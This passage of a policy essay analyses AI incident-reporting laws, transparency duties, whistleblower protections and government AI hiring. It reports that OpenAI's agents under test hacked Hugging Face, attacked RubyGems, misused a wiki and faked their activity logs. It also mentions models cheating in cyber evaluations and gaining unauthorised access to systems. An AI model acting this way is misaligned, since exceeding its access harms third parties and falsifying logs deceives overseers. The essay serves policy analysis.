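| Trigger | Developer discovers an incident involving its frontier model | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | Incident leads to a listed harm, directly or indirectly | Model's involvement leads to a listed harm, directly or indirectly |
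| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| Recipient | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | The state, with a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | EU AI Office |
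| Position in July 2026 | In force | Not in force until January 2027 | In force, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August | Voluntary |

Three of California's four categories require physical harm or large financial losses. Two apply only if someone dies or is injured, either because a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen or altered, or because the developer lost control of the model. The third requires that a catastrophic risk has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a foreign state stole the weights of the most capable model in the world and hurt nobody with them, the developer would usually not have to report the theft.

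The fourth category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company therefore needn't report deception that it set out to elicit, which is sensible, since otherwise every successful test would be an incident. But the exclusion doesn't cover deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of something else.

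The European definition excludes different events. It was written for finished AI systems, and lawmakers later applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. Its use of "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking, whereas SB 53 expressly includes intangible property. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. That reading is persuasive but doesn't bind the courts.

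The AI Act also generally applies to models on the EU market, so a company may argue that a model used internally or still in testing is outside the Act. This is a serious gap because companies often run their most capable models internally, with fewer safeguards, before releasing them.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law, would be stricter. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a LessWrong post, reports that three of the act's four reporting triggers require no harm and that companies would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under the Great American AI Act.

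### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally at the time. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU AI Office, but Herbosch does not say when.

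The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure, both of which a regulator would have wanted to know about.

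California officials decided that the law hadn't required a report. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been injured and the losses were far below $1 billion, so only the category on deception could apply. In July Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR then found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but that evidence came out 16 days after Snow's statement.

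The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger, and the test wasn't designed to elicit them. But OpenAI could still argue that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Under the law, the company decides whether the attack met that standard before it has to tell anyone what happened.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, but that bill also required an incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument.

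A report was probably mandatory under the EU rules, because a model had attacked another company and the Commission's guidelines give cyberattacks as an example of a serious breach. The attack came mainly from an internal model, which the Act might not have covered because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. Herbosch argues that the released model's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. Other lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

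None of the deadlines in the table would have sped up OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were involved and spoke publicly the next day. It would have had until 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the Code and 4 August under California's. Most of the delay came before the discovery. A report from Hugging Face on 16 July would have alerted officials four days before OpenAI knew.

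### RubyGems and the reports that never came

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had caused trouble at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers. On 11 May they began flooding it with hundreds of malicious packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for several days. Its security team called the episode a major attack but didn't know who was behind it.

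Four months passed before outside researchers published evidence, on 11 September, that the packages came from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the researchers say the agents tried to steal users' credentials, while OpenAI says they were using the service to reach the internet for harmless tasks. RubyGems found no evidence that any theft succeeded, and couldn't establish whether AI agents had made the packages.

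According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that either OpenAI hadn't found the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. If it hadn't found the attack, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would never have started.

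A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the EU either, but said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). It isn't clear that OpenAI broke the law. Nobody was hurt, no theft has come to light, and the Act's definition doesn't clearly cover a failed attack.

Yet OpenAI did report a third case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board between May and July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) puts the activity at 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. A disrupted software service seems at least as serious as a misused wiki. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the cases differently, but an outsider can't work them out from the legal definition.

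Herbosch thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing report. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported another case, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Herbosch wants the AI Office to state that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, to specify which near misses do, and to cover internal models when their actions have a substantial effect in the EU. Without such changes, he argues, regulators depend on companies' goodwill, which may not last. The Hugging Face attack was already public when OpenAI came forward, so its candour there is weak evidence that it would disclose incidents nobody else has noticed.

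### What the authorities have received

California had published no count of incident reports by early December 2026. SB 53 requires the California Office of Emergency Services to issue annual summaries starting 1 January 2027, and the agency's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists that date with no report yet filed. The first summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may reveal little beyond a total. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

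The Commission has confirmed individual cases without giving a total. It has at least two reports from OpenAI, one about Hugging Face and one about the German wiki. In September its spokesperson said officials were examining the wiki report but declined to say when it had arrived. That date would show whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after journalists exposed it.

Officials have done more with what they learned from public disclosures. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. According to Euronews, it did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The requests show how a recipient with legal powers can seek more information when the first account is inadequate.

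California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of state law, asking how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his advisers recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Someone who accepts the reporting might well reject the shutdown power, so an advocate has reason to keep them in separate bills.

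### Signs that a scheme is failing

An empty register is an easy failure to spot, but it is also easy to mistake for evidence of safety. If California's first summary shows no incidents, that won't mean 2026 was a safe year, because Cal OES has already said that the year's most famous incident fell below its threshold. Legislators can check for this problem before they pass a law by counting how many of the previous year's known incidents the draft would have covered. SB 53 would have covered few, if any, of the summer's cases.

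A scheme that covers only catastrophes also fails the no-regret test, because it collects no reports if no catastrophe occurs. Including medical tool failures and common security breaches would raise both the cost and the benefits, and without a disaster, the scheme can justify its cost only if it includes them.

The opposite failure is too many trivial reports, which LawAI's amendments might cause. They would make every instance of a model getting round its developer's controls reportable, and UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. As an invented example, suppose five companies each run a million agent tasks a week, and one task in 10,000 involves a minor evasion. That makes 500 reports a week, or 26,000 a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take seven or eight full-time staff, so even a low rate of evasion could overwhelm a small office. Companies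 could instead report common events as quarterly totals and send individual reports only for new or serious ones. Officials would need the power to move a type of event between the two groups as they come to understand it.

It is harder for outsiders to tell when nobody reads the reports, because the register appears to be working. The signs are that companies never receive follow-up questions, other developers never receive warnings, and the annual summary contains totals but no findings. Without exposing any company's secrets, Cal OES could also publish how many reports led to some action and the median number of days it took.

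## Writing transparency duties and whistleblower protections

A transparency duty makes a company publish its reports, so customers, researchers, journalists and rivals get the same facts, and any of them can point out a mistake. When a company instead reports to an agency in confidence, the public has to trust that someone there reads the report and acts on it.

Publication works better when the information is safe to share and many people can use or check it, such as a model's intended uses or a company's testing methods. Confidential reporting suits facts that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as an unrepaired flaw or the abilities of an unreleased model. The agency receiving confidential reports must be able to understand them, while publication can do some good even if the government has no technical staff. If a document contains both kinds of information, a law can require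 a full version for officials and a summary for the public.

### What companies have to write

Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially changed model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. A company can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model.

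Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds the company has set for considering a capability dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. California can penalise companies that don't follow their frameworks, but it doesn't set the level of safety the frameworks must meet.

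New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, with a few changes that favour the regulator. The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A regulator could use New York's wording to challenge a vague framework. The new oversight office can also write rules, including extra publication requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power makes the law easier to update, and gives regulation skeptics a reason to watch the office closely.

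The EU Code of Practice relies more on confidential documents. Its safety chapter covers models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such risk. Signatories send the AI Office a full framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where these would help assess or reduce the risks. They must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which neither state includes in its definition of catastrophic risk.

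| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Framework; report with each new model | Same, with more detail in the framework | Summaries, where needed |
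| Sent to government | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months unless the company sets another schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule; ownership statement every two years | Full framework and model reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the Code; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the Act, whichever is higher |
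| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Voluntary; fines under the Act since August 2026 |

The American penalties are small. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. New York originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut them to come closer to California's. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

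New York adds a useful, low-cost check by letting anyone see which companies accept that the law covers them. The state's office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

State legislators have mostly settled for this kind of duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with European rules and company practice. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047.

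### Thresholds that go stale

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but not the cost threshold. The cost threshold soon looked obsolete, after DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train the base model behind R1.

That figure left out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, salaries and equipment, all of which would have raised it. A cost test therefore depends partly on accounting, and a company near the threshold has a reason to leave expenses out.

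SB 53 has no cost test, but DeepSeek's model would have escaped it too. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's base model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's.

Whether that is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. According to SB 53's preamble, the legislature wanted to track the most advanced research without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If R1 was behind the frontier, the threshold worked as intended. But R1 came close enough to the leading American models to alarm investors, and the legislature acknowledged in the preamble that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

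California's remedy is an annual review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. These are sensible tests, but they favour crude measures. A model's number of users might track its effects more closely than its training does, but nobody knows that number before training. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to pass a bill to make them.

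*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends making it possible to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as update the number. New York's RAISE Act originally included a $100 million test for computing costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but lawmakers replaced it with California's definitions before the law took effect. Revenue is easier to verify than training cost because companies already keep audited accounts. But under a revenue test, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would be exempt from the fuller duties, however capable its models were.

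### The federal rule that never took effect

The Commerce Department's reporting rule, proposed in September 2024, would have required the handful of companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report every quarter on their training plans and their security and safety tests.

Some objections were to the duty itself, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's comments on content, frequency and security. A drafter can shorten the form and require it less often. The security risk is harder to remove, because a single store of test results from every leading developer would attract foreign spies.

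Other critics objected to the Biden administration's use of the survey power in the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for the rule. They said Congress hadn't intended this power to support continuing oversight of a commercial technology. The department could reply that it had long used the act for industrial surveys and that advanced AI plainly matters to defence. No court ruled on the question. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the rule never took effect.

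An advocate can tell whether a critic's objection is legal or is to the duty itself by asking whether the critic would accept the same quarterly report if Congress passed a law requiring it. If so, the objection is legal, and a statute would meet it. Frazier and Rozenshtein evidently have neither objection, since in 2026 they proposed a quarterly survey of developers under the same act. A California statute already requires similar confidential summaries every three months, though these cover only the risks from a company's internal use of its models.

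The Trump administration later asked for some of what the rule would have provided. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to submit their models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The review is voluntary, which largely avoids the dispute over legal authority but lets companies decline.

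The federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their most capable models, write plans for managing severe risks and submit to independent review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By September, the bill had not yet had a committee hearing. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it, possibly without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict and would require disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Skeptics and safety advocates both wanted more information on that subject.

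### What the documents contain and who checks them

In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws added to what companies were already doing voluntarily, though some of the expansion might have happened anyway. The institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

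SB 53 may encourage companies to write vague safety frameworks. If a company promises to halt a release when its model scores above 40 per cent on a named test, the state can fine it for breaking that promise, but a promise to take "appropriate measures" is hard to break. The problem matters more as legislators come to rely on these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account. They assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to establish what each one commits its company to do.

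A company can also rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it published a new version of its framework that dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse changes in that version. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes it and gives a reason. The public can at least see what changed, which would be much harder if the framework were an internal document.

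SB 53 provides no routine way to check whether companies do what they say. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law delivers "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

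Events have mostly confirmed this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed up his investigation of the Hugging Face attack with a subpoena to OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims rest on law much older than SB 53.

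The lawsuit shows one use for published promises. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled yet, but lawyers can compare a company's promises with its actions only if the promises are in writing. The suit also examines only one company, after a famous accident, and doesn't show whether other developers are following their frameworks.

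In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would be a substantive safety duty, since companies would have to do the monitoring as well as describe it. A regulation skeptic who accepts SB 53 as a disclosure law could reasonably treat the amendment as a separate question.

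Estimates of compliance costs are hard to find. Winter and Bullock's figure of a few emails a year applies to the Commerce Department's proposal, and writing a framework takes much more work. Suppose a company employs four people at $400,000 each to produce its documents. The cost would be $1.6 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the fuller duties. That is affordable, but it is more than the largest fine for one violation. A company that cared only about money might therefore publish nothing and pay the fine, unless it expected repeated fines or damage to its reputation.

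### Does disclosure need expert agencies?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure can fail for reasons that better wording won't fix. A law may demand information that nobody can collect. For example, many proposals would require companies to mark AI-generated content with a hidden signature, but experts dispute whether this can work reliably, particularly for text. Words such as "fairness" also have several technical definitions that can conflict, so two companies could both truthfully call their models fair and mean different things.

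They also argue that an agency needs technical expertise to know what to ask for and to verify the answers. Even with that expertise, a disclosure rule may be ineffective, defeat its own purpose, or fall most heavily on some of the companies it covers. SB 53, for example, may defeat its purpose by encouraging companies to make vague promises.

These points reflect a warning against regulating in a panic. After scientists announced a cell controlled by synthetic DNA in 2010, commentators wrongly predicted that amateurs would soon be making plagues at home. Guha and colleagues show that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers on pandemics as a chatbot had given in a widely reported experiment in 2023, so rules for chatbots might do little to reduce the danger. SB 53 partly accommodates this argument by not counting the risk from information that people can readily find elsewhere. But a comparison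 with a 2023 chatbot can't show how much help a 2026 model gives, though a published risk assessment might.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the best answer to Guha and colleagues, and six people, including Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho, worked on both papers. Newsom asked for the report after he vetoed SB 1047, and its recommendations became the basis of SB 53, according to A&O Shearman's *California Adopts Landmark AI Law* (2025). The report argues that AI companies have no settled norms of openness and reveal too little about their data, security, testing and effects on users. Greater transparency would help consumers choose, the public hold companies to account, and legislators decide whether they need to do more. The report calls its approach "trust but verify" and relies on outside evaluators and whistleblowers for much of the verification.

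This largely answers the objection about feasibility, as long as a law requires companies to disclose facts they already have. Most of what SB 53 requires fits that description, including release dates, intended uses and the results of tests the company has chosen to run. The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the most demanding requirements. The objection about verification is stronger. SB 53 adopted the report's publication duties but doesn't require any outside evaluation. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties, and could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses them.

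Redactions show how much transparency duties depend on verification. SB 53 lets a company remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the company must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. If Anthropic had published METR's findings on AI research under this rule, it could still have cut the most useful evidence, as long as it justified the cut and kept the original. But SB 53 gives no official routine power to read the original, so an unjustified redaction would probably be discovered only in an investigation.

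### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee can compare a framework with what the company does. SB 53's new protections apply to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the transparency law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. These provisions do not protect an employee who goes to the press.

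Suppose a billing engineer notices that her company has skipped a test its framework promises. She isn't a covered employee under SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. If the company has kept every promise in its framework and she discovers that a model is dangerous anyway, the general law may not protect her, because there may be no breach to report. SB 53 sets few safety standards, so employees like her may be unprotected when they report much of what worries AI safety advocates.

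The protection is strong for the employees it covers. An employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Courts can order temporary relief before trial and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the whistleblower monthly and share the reports with directors every quarter. These rules make retaliation risky, but they also make it more expensive to defend an ordinary dismissal against a weak claim.

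Oddly, the whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property, while the chapter on company reports requires death or injury. Dealing with a theft that caused $100 million of damage could therefore be among the responsibilities that make someone a covered employee, although the company would usually have no duty to report the theft. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

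The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Obernolte co-sponsors it in the House. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Protection for that last kind of report would fill the gap in the billing engineer's case.

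In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick Senate procedure that any single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. Like Obernolte's bill on CAISI, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Whistleblower protection has some advantages for a no-regret package. It creates no regular paperwork and needs no team of government engineers, and the same law can protect an employee who reports a stolen model or an ordinary breach. But employees still need someone competent to report to, because an official who can't judge whether a skipped test matters may ignore a serious warning or investigate a trivial one.

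### Safe harbors for outside researchers

Independent researchers can test a company's published claims once its model is on the market. Testing safeguards often means trying to defeat them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. A company may close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit. A safe harbor protects people who do this work in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as telling the company about a flaw before publishing it.

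In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers proposed two kinds of safe harbor for AI research. A legal safe harbor would stop companies from suing over good-faith research, and a technical one would stop them from suspending researchers' accounts. The technical safe harbor is harder to design because criminals can also claim to be doing research. Someone has to vet applicants, and a company that does the vetting can favor people who are unlikely to embarrass it. The researchers suggested leaving the selection to independent reviewers such as universities.

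*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and the joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team both recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't include one. Adding one would cost little because it requires no new agency or company filings.

Safe harbors can't give anyone access to an unreleased model, such as the internal one involved in the Hugging Face attack. They would help most with products already in use. Researchers at the University of Michigan could expose the failed sepsis tool because their hospital used it and they had the patients' records. People who test a chatbot from outside usually depend on an account the company can close.

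## Hiring technical experts into government

Incident reports and safety frameworks are of little use to a government that has no staff able to judge them. Hiring technical experts is probably the least disputed of the usual measures. Arnold and Toner put public-sector expertise first among the policies they expected both ethicists and people who fear catastrophe to support, and the Biden and Trump administrations both told agencies to recruit AI experts. Despite this agreement, hiring has been unsteady. The US government recruited AI specialists in 2024, by one estimate lost most of them in 2025, and was recruiting again by the end of that year.

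### Why it takes so long

The US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career technologists, starts its Washington fellows at $86,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Winter and Bullock say that private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. No plausible pay reform would close a gap that large, so governments depend on candidates who will accept less money because they value the work.

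Hiring rules add months to federal recruitment. The average hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, has a target of 80, according to its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took 105 days to fill an IT management post that year, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds*. GAO's personnel office attributed the delay to expert interview panels and checks on qualifications. Those steps protect quality, and the wider rules exist to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters, so a faster process isn't automatically better. But GAO's inspector general warned that good candidates may take other jobs while they wait.

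Security clearances typically take two to six months or more, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. An interim clearance lets someone start work before the final decision and can save months. LawAI says agencies use interim clearances unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied.

Conflicts of interest are hardest to resolve for the people who know most about AI. Employees of AI companies often hold shares that they won't fully own for several years. US officials can't take part in matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher who has just left a developer may be unable to work on that developer's models. Officials can resolve the conflict by selling their shares, and can defer the tax if an ethics office requires the sale, but they can't sell shares they don't yet own.

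The European Union also has to consider nationality. EU staff rules require recruitment on the broadest possible geographical basis, though they forbid reserving a post for citizens of one country. They also normally require staff to be EU citizens, which excludes many researchers at American and British laboratories. Winter and Bullock want the EU to resist political pressure for proportional representation of nationalities. Small countries can reasonably object to leaving AI supervision to officials from two or three large ones, but a team of a dozen specialists can't include someone from each of the 27 member countries.

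### The available routes

Special pay scales suit permanent staff but can take years to create. Congress authorised a separate pay system for cybersecurity experts at the Department of Homeland Security in 2014, and the department launched it in November 2021. The Tech Force, the Trump administration's programme for recruiting technologists, avoids that delay by placing recruits near the top of the ordinary scale, with salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Someone familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience usual at that grade, and that it was unclear how this would affect their colleagues' morale.

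Fixed-term fellowships can bypass competitive hiring. Tech Force fellows serve for about two years under an authority called Schedule A, which doesn't require agencies to rate and rank applicants. In theory, selection could take a few weeks. OPM recruits the fellows, but each agency has to find the money to employ them. A similar division of work weakened the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government ended in 2025. Over the previous ten years, about half of its finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suggests that agencies disliked paying OPM an $8,000 fee for each finalist they hired, and that slow hiring led some finalists to look elsewhere.

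Fellows also leave when their terms end. LawAI proposes letting people who finish the Tech Force apply for permanent posts without competing against the general public, for up to three years after they finish. This would cost very little.

Government agencies can borrow experts from other employers through secondments. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or state government can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four, and the two employers agree on how to split the salary. This can be quick because it requires an agreement between two institutions instead of a public competition. The act doesn't cover companies, but Winter and Bullock suggest changing it to include them. Company staff would bring both recent experience of the most advanced models and conflicts of interest.

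Contractors can start within weeks if the government already has a suitable contract, and it can stop paying them when the job ends, but they often cost more per person. Bennett reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that former officials expected agencies that lost their AI experts in 2025 to depend more on costlier outside firms. An agency also needs at least a few experts of its own to write the contract and judge the work.

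Winter and Bullock also propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. Like extra government staff hired for emergencies, the reserve would be a form of insurance. If 40 people each received $10,000 a year for a week of exercises, it would cost $400,000 a year, less than the salaries of three Tech Force engineers. It could respond within days only if its members already had clearances, contracts and conflict checks. It would also put company employees close to government decisions. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technologists as part-time reserve officers, including serving executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, companies with military business.

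### The American record

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI started a national hiring drive. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people and fellowship programmes had hired another 22, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The agencies' figures were self-reported and covered "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, which included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters, so the number of engineers was smaller. Agencies planned to hire 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed 350 beyond that.

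Agencies had hired more than 200 AI experts by the summer of 2024, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In September, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the government had met all 13 of the order's management and talent requirements that GAO checked. These included organising a task force and setting up a White House council, neither of which requires the government to retain the people it hires.

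Angelica Quirarte, who recruited for the drive, told Bennett that she had helped hire about 250 people in less than a year. By April 2025, she estimated that about 25 of them still worked for the federal government. Her estimate is not an official count, but several other former officials also said that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the hires.

The losses went far beyond AI specialists. Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications staff left the government, according to Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026). After new hires, the net loss was 17,228. Only about 450 of those who left were laid off. The administration emphasises that most people weren't laid off, but many of those who left say they resigned because of threatened layoffs or a toxic workplace.

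In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. It also proposed a talent exchange to let agencies quickly lend each other data scientists and engineers. In December it announced the Tech Force, with a goal of 1,000 people in the first cohort.

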